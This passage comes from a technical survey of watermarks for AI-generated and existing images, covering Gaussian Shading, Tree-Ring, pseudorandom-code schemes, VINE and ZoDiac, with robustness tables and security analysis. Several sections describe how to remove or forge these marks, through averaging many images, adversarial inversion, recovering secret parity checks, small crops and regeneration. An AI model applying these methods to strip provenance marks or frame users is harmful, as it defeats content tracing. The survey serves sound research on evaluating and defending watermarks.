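where b is the encrypted bit, u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the bell curve. If u is 0.5, a bit of 0 gives Φ⁻¹(0.25), or −0.67, and a bit of 1 gives Φ⁻¹(0.75), or +0.67.

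The marked noise has the same distribution as ordinary noise. Let f(z) be the height of the normal curve at z. Once a bit has selected one half of the curve, the density there must double to 2f(z) so that the total probability remains 1. Each half comes up with probability one half, so the overall density at any point is

½ × 2f(z) = f(z)

which is the original bell curve. The encryption is essential to this result. Without it, a payload made up entirely of ones would make all 16,384 values positive, and even an ordinary payload would force groups of 64 values to share a sign.

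This gives a proof that marking does not lower image quality. Anyone who could reliably tell marked images from unmarked ones could use the same test, with the model, to tell the cipher's output from truly random bits. A secure cipher rules this out, so no practical measure of quality can detect a difference. In the experiments, the average FID was 25.20 with the mark and 25.23 without it. For Tree-Ring with a random key it was 25.43, a small but statistically significant difference.

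The proof covers a single image, or many images if each uses a fresh stretch of cipher output. If a provider reuses a key and payload, all of a user's images start from noise with the same 16,384 signs, which ordinary noise would never repeat. Schemes based on pseudorandom codes aim to remove this weakness.

### Decoding by majority vote

The detector inverts the image to recover the starting noise and keeps only the sign of each value. It decrypts the signs with the secret key, which gives 64 readings of each payload bit, and takes the more common reading as the bit's value.

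Suppose distortion is so severe that inversion gets only 60 percent of the signs right. On average, 38.4 of a bit's 64 readings are correct. If the errors are independent, the number of correct readings follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(64 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.9. The majority vote is wrong if 31 or fewer readings are correct, which has a probability of 4.0 percent. An exact tie has a probability of 2.7 percent and produces the wrong bit half the time. Each bit therefore has about a 5 percent chance of being wrong, which gives about 14 wrong bits out of 256 on average.

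A 256-bit detector can tolerate far more because it needs only about 65 percent of the bits to match. Even if only 53 percent of the signs are right, barely better than chance, the vote recovers about 68 percent of the bits.

An experiment in *Gaussian Shading* supports the calculation. It inverted marked images with the original model, flipped a share of the signs at random, and generated new images from the result. The payload remained readable as long as fewer than 40 percent of the signs were flipped. Above that share, the picture changed considerably, so the images that lost the mark were no longer the ones the provider wanted to protect.

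A larger payload leaves room for fewer copies of each bit, which makes detection less accurate. Averaged over nine kinds of distortion, the detector read 99.6 percent of bits correctly with a 64-bit payload, 97 percent with 256 bits, 88 percent with 1,024 and 73 percent with 4,096. Cutting the bell curve into four slices instead of two lets each value hold two bits. This doubles the payload to 512 bits, but accuracy drops to 86 percent because a small error can move a value into a neighbouring slice.

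### Robustness in the 2024 comparison

The tests in *Gaussian Shading* used 1,000 images for each method and set the false positive rate at one in a million. These are the shares of marked images that each detector caught on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Change to the image | Gaussian Shading | Tree-Ring, random key | Stable Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 99.7% | 99.4% | 19.8% |
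| Gaussian blur | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 99.5% | 7.7% | 40.4% |
| Brightness increased sixfold | 97.9% | 9.2% | 84.9% |
| Average of all nine changes | 99.6% | 79.5% | 38.5% |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the nine individual results. The paper reports higher averages for Tree-Ring (90.6 percent) and Stable Signature (49.6 percent), apparently because it adds the score for unaltered images to the total but still divides by nine. Correcting this increases Gaussian Shading's lead.

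The scheme could also identify users. In a simulated service with a million users, it traced nearly every image to the right user after seven of the nine changes, and 95 percent of images after the change in brightness. RingID, by comparison, supports up to 2,048 keys.

The comparison left out rotation, which Tree-Ring's rings were designed to withstand, and it tested Tree-Ring with a random key instead of the rings. Rotation is a plausible weakness of Gaussian Shading because the detector must match each recovered sign to its payload bit, and rotating the image moves the signs. GaussMarker, a 2025 scheme, combines a Fourier pattern with marked noise values to compensate for this weakness against geometric changes.

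### A detector that has to run the model

Reading either watermark requires the image model's encoder and a denoiser that can work back from an image to its starting noise. Wen and colleagues saw this as an advantage because an attacker without the model cannot check whether a removal attempt has worked. Journalists or social networks without the model also have to send their images to the provider and trust the answer. To check for Gaussian Shading themselves, they would need the secret key as well as the model. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) treats verification by third parties as a separate task and uses a pseudorandom code to carry a 32-bit seed in part of the noise.

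This protection is limited because a related model can often do the inversion too. Attackers have used this to forge marks with models they control. *Gaussian Shading* itself warns that someone with the provider's model can invert an innocent user's image and generate harmful content that traces back to that user.

Detection is also slow. A post-hoc detector typically makes a single pass through one network, whereas standard inversion runs the denoiser 50 times. Yang and colleagues measured about 0.025 seconds per run for Stable Diffusion on a professional graphics processor, or 1.2 seconds per image, not including the encoder. At that speed, a site that checks a billion images a day would need about 14,000 processors running continuously. Yang and colleagues also trained a one-step inverter that takes 0.036 seconds, which would reduce the number to a little over 400. They expect that faster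 inversion could also reduce the computation needed for removal attacks, because some attacks must calculate how each change to the image affects every step of the inversion.

The choice of sampler limits where these watermarks can work. Wen and colleagues designed Tree-Ring for DDIM, but *Gaussian Shading* showed that ordinary DDIM inversion could also read watermarks in images from four other deterministic samplers. Under distortion, it recovered between 96 and 97 percent of payload bits with all five. The number of steps mattered little, and detection worked almost perfectly on unaltered images even when generation took 100 steps and inversion only 10. When a sampler adds fresh noise at every step, however, the finished image depends on random numbers that the detector cannot recover. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like all watermarks read by inversion, fails with such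 samplers.

Inversion also works poorly for models that generate an image in very few steps, because it is accurate only for small steps and these models may go from noise to image in just one. On SDXL-Turbo, a one-step model, ordinary inversion detected Tree-Ring in 56 percent of unaltered images and 20 percent of distorted ones, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which does not support DDIM, ordinary inversion in 20 steps detected the mark in 96 percent of unaltered images but only 16 percent of distorted ones.

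Gaussian Shading was more robust on both models. Ordinary inversion still recovered 86 percent of its bits from distorted SDXL-Turbo images and 92 percent from distorted Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, far more than a detector needs. One likely reason is that its payload covers the whole latent, while Tree-Ring depends on a few hundred entries. The one-step inverter helped Tree-Ring most, raising detection on distorted images to 86 percent for SDXL-Turbo and 98 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5. However, the provider has to train such an inverter for each model. The tests again left out rotation and scaling.

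Samplers built to be exactly reversible cannot replace DDIM inversion for detecting watermarks. One such sampler, BELM, reconstructs unaltered images accurately, which is useful for editing. But when Yang and colleagues cropped images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, detection of Tree-Ring fell to 0.1 percent with BELM, while plain 50-step DDIM inversion detected it in every image. A cropped image no longer lies on the path that the sampler was built to retrace, and the sampler's errors build up quickly.

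### How a newer scheme compares under attack

Most successors keep the basic design but arrange the mark in the noise differently. T2SMark (2025), for example, aims to improve robustness without making a provider's images less varied. In *PGID*, Duong, Lei and Lau (2026) compared T2SMark with Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and a pseudorandom-code watermark under a removal attack that targets inversion. The attacker uses a proxy model to make small changes to the image until it inverts to different noise. These tests used 100 attacked images per scheme and proxy model, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as both the provider's model and the proxy.

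After the shortest version of the attack, the detector found Tree-Ring's mark in 24 percent of images, T2SMark's in half, and the other two schemes' marks in none. After the longest version, it found T2SMark's mark in every image, but half of the payload's bits were wrong, which made it unreadable. T2SMark could therefore show that an image came from the provider, but not which user had made it.

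Gaussian Shading failed completely partly because its detector flags only images with improbably many matching payload bits. An unmarked image would match 50 percent of the bits on average, but the shortest attack left 26 percent correct and the longest left less than 1 percent. The attack had reversed the payload instead of erasing it. A detector that also flagged improbably few matches would have caught most of these images, unless the attacker had stopped when about half the bits matched.

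Duong and colleagues propose a defence that needs no training. Their detector alternates between partly inverting an image and denoising it again, with slightly more denoising than inversion, so that the model gradually removes the attacker's changes. It then runs a normal full inversion. In the main tests this restored detection to at least 97 percent for all four schemes. With different settings, the detector rejected most forged images and still recognised more than 90 percent of genuine ones, but the provider has to decide which settings to use on a suspicious image. The settings may also need adjusting for each scheme and model. With the settings used against removal, the detector runs the denoiser about 200 times per image, four times as many as standard inversion.

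## The pseudorandom-code watermark and hiding a mark from everyone without the key

A provider that marks all its images with one key repeats something in every image, and anyone who collects enough of them can estimate what it is. In 2024 Yang, Ci and colleagues, in *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, did this by simple arithmetic. They assumed that a mark adds the same faint pattern δ to every picture, and estimated it as

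δ ≈ (average of n marked images) − (average of n unmarked images)

When n marked images are averaged, their differing contents blur into a nearly even grey as n grows, while the shared mark δ keeps its full strength. Subtracting the estimate of δ from a marked image removes the mark, and adding it to a clean image forges one. The attacker can use ordinary photographs from the internet in place of unmarked versions of the same pictures.

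*Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, an earlier version of the study, tested the method on ten image watermarks. Tree-Ring's AUC fell to about 0.2, so the treated images matched the key less well than unmarked images did. When the attack averaged 5,000 images and the false positive rate was one percent, the detector still found the mark in 14 percent of treated images, but it accepted every forgery. Gaussian Shading kept 56 percent of its bits, too few for detection, although subtracting its unusually strong pattern visibly damaged the images. Stable Signature, HiDDeN and RivaGAN kept more than 95 percent because their networks fit the mark to each picture. Using several keys helps only partly, as the AUC after removal stayed above 0.7 when the attacker's collection mixed three Tree-Ring patterns.

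### Less variety from one key

A repeated pattern also makes the pictures resemble each other. In Gaussian Shading, the same signs repeat when a provider reuses a key and payload, and these signs influence the layout. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) measured the perceptual distance between images generated from the same prompt, using ten prompts and 100 images for each. The average distance was 0.757 without a mark and 0.650 with Gaussian Shading. For a prompt about a rose breaking through ice, Gaussian Shading put the flower in the same place every time. *T2SMark* (2025) shows similarly uniform layouts for skiers and giraffes. People who generate several images to pick the best one would notice the similarity.

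The original tests of Gaussian Shading missed this loss of variety. Gunn and colleagues infer from the published code that the tests used a new key for every image. *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that variety returns if the provider keeps the same key but changes the nonce, a number that alters the cipher's output, for each image. The detector then has to identify the nonce for each suspect image. *Gaussian Shading++* acknowledges that managing a separate cipher key for each image is a problem.

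The size of the loss depends on how it is measured. Using a different measure, *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) found that reusing a key reduced variety by 9.1 percent for Gaussian Shading and 13.2 percent for a scheme called SEAL, but did not reduce it for Tree-Ring. In *ShapeMark*, Qian, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoid a fixed pattern by shuffling the positions of the noise values without changing the values.

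### What undetectability requires

Gunn and colleagues set out to leave no pattern that anyone without the key could find. Their definition imagines a tester who may request any number of images, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier results, and who must then guess whether the service marks its output. The mark is undetectable if, for every efficient testing program,

|P(guesses "marked" when the service marks) − P(guesses "marked" when it doesn't)|

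is negligible. Here n is the number of values in the latent. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of n, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c.

Because the definition covers many images at once, it rules out the averaging attack. If an average revealed a pattern, computing it would distinguish marked images from unmarked ones. The definition also protects image quality, because FID is computed over a set of images and a mark that measurably worsened it would be detectable. Post-hoc marks cannot meet the definition without further assumptions, since anyone who has the original image can compare it with the marked one.

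Hiding the mark also has a commercial motive, because some customers would pay more for unmarked images, which puts a company that marks its output at a disadvantage. Gunn and colleagues suggest giving the detection key only to large platforms such as Meta and X, which could then filter disinformation while nobody else could tell marked images from unmarked ones.

### Parity checks in the signs

The scheme relies on a pseudorandom code, a kind of error-correcting code that Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024. The encoder produces a new codeword each time, even for the same message, and the codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. In the definition given by *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026), the decoder uses the key to recover the message as long as the number of flipped bits stays below a limit.

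To mark an image, the provider draws ordinary noise y and a codeword c made of +1s and −1s, and starts generation from

z_i = c_i |y_i|

As in Gaussian Shading, chance still sets the sizes, so telling marked noise from ordinary noise would require telling codewords from coin tosses.

The detector has no stored copy of the codeword to compare with an image. Its key is instead a secret list of parity checks, each naming a few positions whose bits must add up to an even number. A toy code with six bits could have three checks:

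- bits 1, 2 and 4
- bits 2, 3 and 5
- bits 1, 3 and 6

The encoder picks the first three bits at random, say 1, 0, 1. The first check then requires bit 4 to be 1, because 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is even. The second requires bit 5 to be 1 and the third requires bit 6 to be 0, so the codeword is 101110. For the next image the random bits might be 0, 1, 1, which gives 011101. Across all eight possible codewords, each position holds a 1 exactly half the time, so averaging many codewords doesn't reveal the mark. Someone with the key can still see that all three sums are even.

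Suppose compression flips bit 2 of the first codeword, giving 111110. The first two checks now fail because their sums are 3, which is odd, and only the third still holds. A random string passes each check half the time, so three checks provide little evidence of a watermark. With the settings of Gunn and colleagues, the real code has about 15,800 checks on 16,384 positions.

If each sign is wrong with probability p and each check covers t positions, the expected share of checks that hold is

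½ [1 + (1 − 2p)^t]

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.4 percent of the signs were wrong in unedited images. With t = 3, about 81 percent of checks would then hold. In an unmarked image, 50 percent would hold, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Even with a quarter of the signs wrong, 56 percent would hold, and the mark would still be unmistakable. The actual detector does better than this simple count because it gives more weight to large noise values, whose signs are less likely to have flipped.

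Larger checks are harder for an outsider to find, but they tolerate fewer errors. With t = 7, 66 percent of checks would hold for an unedited image, but only 50.4 percent would hold if a quarter of the signs were wrong, which is within the range expected by chance.

The encoder also flips about 2 percent of the bits on purpose. Otherwise, an attacker could collect codewords and find the checks by solving linear equations. The errors turn this task into a version of *learning parity with noise*, which cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof of undetectability assumes this hardness and also requires t to grow with the size of the latent.

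A second theorem needs no such assumption. For any image made without knowledge of the key, the chance that a randomly drawn key flags it is at most the false positive rate the provider chose. Unlike the bit-matching calculation, this bound doesn't depend on how unmarked images behave. But it is an average over keys, so an individual key could exceed that rate. Neither theorem covers whether the watermark survives edits, which depends on how many signs inversion gets wrong.

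### Measured quality, payload and survival

Gunn and colleagues tested the scheme on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with t = 3 in most experiments. The FID scores below are high because each set had only 500 images, so only the differences between scores matter.

| Watermark | FID against photographs | FID against unmarked generated images | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 63.5 | 0.757 |
| Pseudorandom code | 76.6 | 63.7 | 0.759 |
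| Tree-Ring | 77.3 | 68.7 | 0.741 |
| Gaussian Shading | 77.9 | 69.9 | 0.650 |
| Stable Signature | 78.3 | 70.1 | 0.731 |

The small differences between the first two rows are within the measurement error. Gunn and colleagues also trained an image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. It learned to recognise every other tested scheme perfectly, but it was right only half the time on new images with the pseudorandom code. This is good evidence that ordinary machine learning can't detect the mark, but the test doesn't cover attacks that search for parity relations.

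The messages in these tests were 512 bits long, and unaltered images could carry about 2,500 bits. Reading the message is slower and less robust than detecting the mark, so a damaged image may still be traceable to the provider after its message can no longer be read.

At a false positive rate of one percent, none of the attacks brought detection below 99 percent while keeping FID under 70. Heavy JPEG compression lowered detection to 94 percent but blurred the images. However, Gunn and colleagues claim the best robustness only among the three marks that affected quality least, and the other two were older post-hoc schemes. The attack on inversion that Duong and colleagues tested showed that a statistically hidden mark may still be easy to erase. Such a mark is also subject to the general limits on robust watermarks.

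### What the attacks call into question

Gunn and colleagues warn that their setting of t = 3 is not safe against a motivated adversary. An attacker can try possible checks and see which ones hold unusually often in marked images. Gunn and colleagues estimate that this takes about n^(t−1) steps, or 270 million for t = 3, and suggest t = 7 for real secrecy. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) estimates n³ steps, about 4 trillion, which is also within reach of ordinary computers.

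In their cryptanalysis, Wang and colleagues found attacks that need much less computation, but they studied a version of the code with a public encoding key. In that version, anyone can add the mark, but only the holder of a secret key can detect it. Gunn and colleagues keep both keys secret, so these computation estimates do not carry over directly to their scheme.

With the encoding key, an attacker can recover some of the secret checks in about 2^22 operations for t = 3 and 2^45 for t = 7. The scheme's nominal security levels are 2^39 and 2^86, and cryptographers usually aim for 2^128. In tests on Stable Diffusion images with t = 3, the attacker recovered fewer than six checks on average, but these were enough to recognise the mark in 93 percent of trials without false alarms. The attack also worked with a proxy model, though the rate fell to 61 percent with a less similar proxy.

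Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in how the published code generates keys. With t = 3, nearly every key forces the bits at some pairs of positions to always agree or always differ, apart from the deliberate errors. An attacker should be able to detect this without the encoding key by comparing the signs at all 134 million pairs of positions across a batch of images. A corrected key generator makes such keys extremely rare but runs more slowly.

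Wang and colleagues' third attack recovers the deliberate errors in a codeword and then adjusts the image until inversion returns the opposite signs. It removed the mark from 67 of 100 images when no pixel changed by more than about 3 percent of the brightness range, and from 96 when the limit was 6 percent. The code would need more than 16 million positions to reach a security level of 2^128 against this attack, but the largest latent they consider has 65,536.

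A public encoding key therefore looks impractical for images at present. If both keys are secret, the main doubt is about the choice of t. Setting t = 3 gives the robustness that Gunn and colleagues measured, but an attacker could then find the checks by searching for them. By their formula, t = 7 raises the search to about 2^84 steps, but the detector then tolerates far fewer errors. They did not try to optimise the search, so a faster one may exist.

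### Newer codes

Christ and colleagues propose a code that may resist much stronger attacks. The best attacks on earlier pseudorandom codes take quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of n. Attacks on the new code may need nearly exponential time. Its security depends on a new conjecture that certain secretly permuted codes look random, and cryptographers have had far less time to test this than the hardness of learning parity with noise.

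Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes*, present a code that hides the payload, but they don't promise that it hides the presence of a mark. Each image carries its own random 64-bit nonce in one part of the sign pattern. The detector reads the nonce and combines it with the secret key to decrypt the payload, so the provider doesn't need to record which nonce belongs to which image.

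A fixed mask covers the part of the codeword that contains the nonce. Adding two codewords cancels the mask and exposes a relation between their nonces, so the code is not truly pseudorandom. Wang and colleagues accept this because the nonce is random and contains no information about the user. Giving up full pseudorandomness lets them choose an error-correcting code purely for its robustness. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, their watermark had higher detection accuracy than Gaussian Shading, T2SMark and the pseudorandom-code watermark under all 56 image changes they tried, with a false positive rate below one in 100,000.

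## VINE and ZoDiac, diffusion models used to embed watermarks in existing images

A watermark in a generator's weights or starting noise can mark only the images that generator produces. Photographers and news agencies need to watermark existing pictures without visibly changing them. Starting-noise schemes do not adapt easily to this task. In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (2024), Lu, Zhou and colleagues inverted photographs, marked the recovered noise with Tree-Ring, RingID or Gaussian Shading, and regenerated the images. The results differed noticeably from the originals.

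Two methods from 2024 use a diffusion model to watermark existing images more faithfully. VINE, by Lu and colleagues, adapts a one-step image generator to embed a 100-bit watermark in a single pass. ZoDiac searches for starting noise that contains a ring pattern and still produces almost the same image. Both are meant to survive AI editing, which can erase a watermark even when the user isn't trying to remove it.

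### Four kinds of AI editing

Lu and colleagues built a benchmark called W-Bench to measure this damage. It covers four kinds of editing:

- **Regeneration** adds noise to the image, or inverts it, and has a diffusion model restore it.
- **Global editing** follows a text instruction, such as a change of style, and may redraw any part of the picture.
- **Local editing** redraws only a chosen region, which in these tests covered 10 to 60 percent of the picture.
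- **Image-to-video generation** turns the picture into a short clip, and the detector looks for the mark in the later frames.

Global editors often change more than the user asked for. Replacing one object can also slightly alter the background, which can damage a faint watermark even if the background looks the same. The detector in W-Bench receives only the edited image, as it would in practice.

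### Which details an edit destroys

To find out where a mark could survive, Lu and colleagues added a ring to the Fourier transform of a photograph, at low, middle or high frequencies. They then edited the photograph with and without the ring and compared the results:

D = |F(E(x_w)) − F(E(x))|

Here x is the original photograph, x_w is the version with the ring, E is the edit and F is the Fourier transform. If the ring is still visible in D, it survived the edit.

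On average across 1,000 images, the edits mostly erased rings at middle and high frequencies and left low-frequency rings largely intact. Lu and colleagues suggest that text-to-image models learn to match a picture's overall content to its description, and so reproduce fine detail less faithfully. Image-to-video generation, however, removed the rings at all frequencies, probably because objects and the camera move between frames.

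Concentrating a watermark in an image's low frequencies does not guarantee that it will survive editing. Two older watermarks, CIN and TrustMark, are also concentrated there but did poorly under several edits. Lu and colleagues suspect that these watermarks are too weak.

HiDDeN trains a watermark to survive compression and cropping by applying them between the embedder and the detector. Doing the same with a diffusion-based editor takes too much memory, because the training signal has to pass back through every denoising step. Lu and colleagues found that pixelation and defocus blur affect an image's frequencies in much the same way as editing, while JPEG compression does not. They therefore trained VINE on several kinds of blur instead of an editor, along with ordinary changes in brightness, contrast, noise and compression.

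### Turning an image generator into an embedder

Training a watermark to survive blur pushes it into low frequencies, where it is easier to see. Lu and colleagues hoped that a pretrained image generator would hide the watermark better, because such a model has already learned what natural images look like. This knowledge is the "generative prior" in their title. They chose SDXL-Turbo because it generates an image in one step, so the training signal passes through only one denoising step.

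A small added network first merges the photograph with the 100 payload bits. SDXL-Turbo's encoder, denoiser and decoder then process the result, with an empty prompt, to produce the marked photograph. Compressing the image into a latent loses fine detail, so extra connections carry information directly from the encoder to the decoder. A separate network reads the bits.

Training begins with the denoiser and decoder frozen and puts most weight on reading the payload. Once the reader gets more than 85 percent of the bits right, all the parameters are trained together, with more emphasis on image quality. This produces VINE-B, the base version, which has not been trained against an AI editor.

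A third stage fine-tunes VINE-B with InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows text instructions, to produce VINE-R, the more robust version. To save memory, this stage runs the editor normally but computes the corrections to the embedder as if the editor had left the image unchanged. This shortcut failed when Lu and colleagues used it from the start of training, but worked on a model that could already embed a mark.

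### VINE's results on its own benchmark

The table gives the share of edited images in which each detector found the mark, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The pixel error, calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratios, is the typical difference between the marked and original images as a share of the full brightness range.

| Watermark | Pixel error | Regeneration with random noise | Global editing (UltraEdit) | Local editing (UltraEdit) | Image-to-video |
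|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE-R | 1.4% | 99.7% | 86.9% | 100% | 36.3% |
| VINE-B | 0.9% | 91.0% | 80.9% | 99.6% | 25.4% |
| StegaStamp | 3.3% | 91.1% | 51.2% | 98.8% | 30.9% |
| MBRS | 4.3% | 99.5% | 7.5% | 99.6% | 13.6% |
| SepMark | 1.7% | 61.2% | 51.8% | 92.9% | 8.8% |
| TrustMark | 0.9% | 9.2% | 43.5% | 76.6% | 39.6% |

VINE's clearest advantage is in global editing with UltraEdit, which followed instructions more closely than the other two global editors tested. MBRS matched VINE-R under regeneration, but it carries only 30 bits and visibly shifts the colours. With a different local editor, StegaStamp and SepMark scored 99 and 97 percent, compared with 93 for VINE-R.

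The video results depend heavily on the generator. The figures in the table come from Stable Video Diffusion. With another model, MAGE+, and a different set of pictures, the detector found VINE-R's mark in 91 percent of cases and the StegaStamp and TrustMark marks in 89 percent each.

### What the generative prior contributed

Lu and colleagues also trained versions of VINE without some of its parts, which makes it possible to test whether the pretrained generator made the watermark robust.

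| Version | Pixel error | Regeneration | Global editing (UltraEdit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no blur in training | 1.2% | 54.6% | 32.6% |
| Small network, with blur | 1.6% | 86.9% | 62.1% |
| Small network, with blur and InstructPix2Pix | 2.7% | 98.6% | 84.6% |
| VINE-R design, starting from random weights | 1.7% | 99.7% | 84.7% |
| VINE-R, starting from SDXL-Turbo's weights | 1.4% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

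Most of the robustness came from the training distortions. Blur alone raised detection after regeneration by 32 percentage points, and a small network with no generative prior came close to VINE-R once its training included InstructPix2Pix. Starting from SDXL-Turbo's weights instead of random ones made almost no difference to detection but improved the images, lowering FID from 1.03 to 0.15. A designer could use that gain to embed a stronger mark, but the experiment does not support the idea that a generative prior by itself makes a mark robust.

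Training on one editor helped against another. InstructPix2Pix was the only editor used to train VINE-R, yet VINE-R's detection rate under UltraEdit was six percentage points higher than VINE-B's. Both editors follow text instructions, so this is weak evidence that the training would help against editors that work differently.

### ZoDiac: searching for noise that carries the mark

ZoDiac requires no training. In *Attack-Resilient Image Watermarking Using Stable Diffusion*, Zhang, Bearfield and colleagues (2024) observe that many different starting noises lead to nearly the same picture. ZoDiac searches for one that also contains the mark.

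It first inverts the photograph to estimate its starting noise, then writes Tree-Ring's pattern of rings into the noise and generates an image. Because the rings have changed the picture, ZoDiac compares it with the original and adjusts the noise to reduce the loss

L = L_2 + 0.1 L_s + 0.01 L_p

L_2 measures pixel differences, L_s measures the loss of structural similarity, and L_p measures the differences that people are likely to notice. ZoDiac writes the rings in again before each round, so the adjustments cannot remove them. The model's weights stay fixed, and the search runs for at most 100 rounds. Starting from inverted noise makes the search much faster, as starting from random noise takes hundreds of rounds and still gives a worse match.

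The regenerated picture x̂ is still not quite the same as the original x, so ZoDiac blends the two:

x̄ = x̂ + γ(x − x̂)

Setting γ to 0 gives the regenerated picture, and setting it to 1 gives the unmarked original. ZoDiac picks the smallest γ that brings structural similarity to 0.92. The detector inverts a suspect image and applies Tree-Ring's statistical test to the recovered noise.

### ZoDiac's results

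Zhang and colleagues tested 500 images each from collections of photographs, AI-generated pictures and paintings. The table shows detection rates for the photographs.

| Detector | False positive rate | Regeneration | 90-degree rotation | Nine other changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoDiac, loose threshold | 6.2% | 98.8% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| ZoDiac, strict threshold | 0.4% | 93.8% | 10.6% | 16.6% |
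| StegaStamp | 5.6% | 28.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| CIN | 2.6% | 47.8% | 21.6% | 0.2% |
| SSL | 0% | 0% | 95.2% | 0% |

ZoDiac's headline results use the loose threshold, which wrongly flags about one unmarked photograph in sixteen, far too many for a large platform. The strict threshold allows a fairer comparison. Under it, ZoDiac still does much better than the other methods after regeneration, though its advantage under combined changes shrinks. The strict threshold's false positive rate of 0.4 percent would still be too high for a large platform, and that estimate is based on only two errors in 500 test images.

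Rotation defeats the watermark, as it does Tree-Ring's, but the detector can try a series of angles. In the tests, this restored detection to 99 percent. It also raised the false positive rate to between 1.4 and 3.4 percent at the strict threshold, because each angle tried adds another chance of a false match.

Zhang and colleagues attribute ZoDiac's resilience to the repeated cycle of removing and adding noise during generation. They tested this by varying the number of denoising steps used to embed the mark. Detection after regeneration was 71 percent with no steps (using only the encoder and decoder), 97 percent with one step, and 99 percent with 50. The denoiser evidently matters, but one step provides nearly all the benefit, so repetition explains little of it. ZoDiac's larger changes to the picture may also help, because under the proven bound on removal by regeneration, a stronger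 mark takes more noise to remove.

### Speed, fidelity and keys

| | VINE | ZoDiac |
|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 0.08 seconds | 45 to 256 seconds to embed |
| Pixel error | 0.9% or 1.4% | About 3.4% |
| Payload | 100 bits | None |
| Reading the mark | One pass through a network | Inversion with a diffusion model |
| What must stay secret | The weights of the trained networks | The ring values and where they are placed |

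VINE is hundreds to thousands of times faster than ZoDiac. ZoDiac is fastest with a single denoising step, which reduces robustness only slightly, but 45 seconds per image is still too slow for a busy photo agency. ZoDiac's images also differ more from the originals than VINE's do, with an error close to StegaStamp's.

Lu and colleagues did not test ZoDiac, and their regeneration results cannot be compared directly with those of Zhang and colleagues. Both studies tested StegaStamp, but Zhang and colleagues detected its mark in 29 percent of regenerated photographs, while Lu and colleagues detected it in 91 percent, using a stricter false positive limit and a range of noise levels. The strength of a regeneration attack evidently depends greatly on how it is carried out.

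VINE has no separate key. Someone who has its embedder can write any payload, including another user's, into any picture. Publishing the networks would let anyone check for the mark, but also forge it. An owner who wants a private mark has to train a separate pair of networks, and Lu and colleagues used eight high-end graphics processors to train theirs.

ZoDiac's key is a set of random ring values, which an owner can change freely, but someone can overwrite the mark without knowing them. When Zhang and colleagues embedded a second mark using the same model and the same placement, the detector found the original in only 11 percent of images. If either the model or the placement was different, it found the original in at least 99 percent. Because ZoDiac runs on public versions of Stable Diffusion, much of its protection depends on hiding the placement, and a latent with four layers has few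 places to put the rings.

### Tests with other editors

Later tests of ZoDiac were less favourable. *WaterFlow* (2025) reran it on three datasets and found the watermark in 75 to 80 percent of images on average. The rate was at least 80 percent in nine of the twelve tests and below 50 percent in the other three.

A bigger problem is "visual paraphrasing", in which an image-to-image model redraws a picture while keeping its meaning. In *The Brittleness of AI-Generated Image Watermarking Techniques* (2024), ZoDiac's detection rate was only 46 percent even under the mildest paraphrasing, and 6.5 percent under the strongest. Stronger paraphrasing also changed the content more, so the lower figure partly reflects pictures that were no longer close copies. *Peccavi* (2025) says ZoDiac resists regeneration but ranks paraphrasing as the most effective way to remove watermarks.

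VINE has held up well against regeneration with a newer model. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues used FLUX, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, to try to remove the watermark from 1,000 images. The detector still found VINE's watermark in 87.8 percent of them, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. With older regeneration methods, the watermark survived in at least 97 percent. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) reports that powerful regeneration can overcome VINE, and both results could hold if that paper used a stronger attack.

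Pleimling and colleagues reduced detection much further, to 6.6 percent, with a much simpler change, cropping away less than 1 percent of each picture and then resizing it. They found that VINE's mark is concentrated near the edges of the image, where it is sometimes visible. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, also found that a small crop or a two-degree rotation nearly always defeated VINE, even on otherwise unedited pictures.

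VINE's training helps explain this. It included many kinds of blur, noise and colour change, but no cropping or rotation between embedding and reading. Stable Signature's extractor was similarly weak against damage missing from its training. The gap is serious for VINE because people often crop pictures with no intention of removing a watermark.

### When an ordinary edit erases the mark

Wu and colleagues then tested editing with FLUX.1 Kontext, a 2025 model that follows text instructions. They marked pictures of bedrooms and churches and a set of general photographs, and set the false positive rate at one percent, ten times the rate in W-Bench. The table shows how often the detector still found VINE's mark after editing.

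| Editor | Bedrooms | Churches | General photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 23.9% | 42.2% | 65.0% |
| DiffusionCLIP | 99.8% | 100% | Not tested |
| Eff-Diff | 83.2% | 97.7% | Not tested |

Each set had only 30 test images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between editors is too large to be chance. TrustMark and SleeperMark also did badly with FLUX.1 Kontext, at 16 to 75 percent. One possible reason is that the two older editors add some noise to the original picture and rebuild it, while FLUX.1 Kontext generates a new picture from noise and uses the original as a reference.

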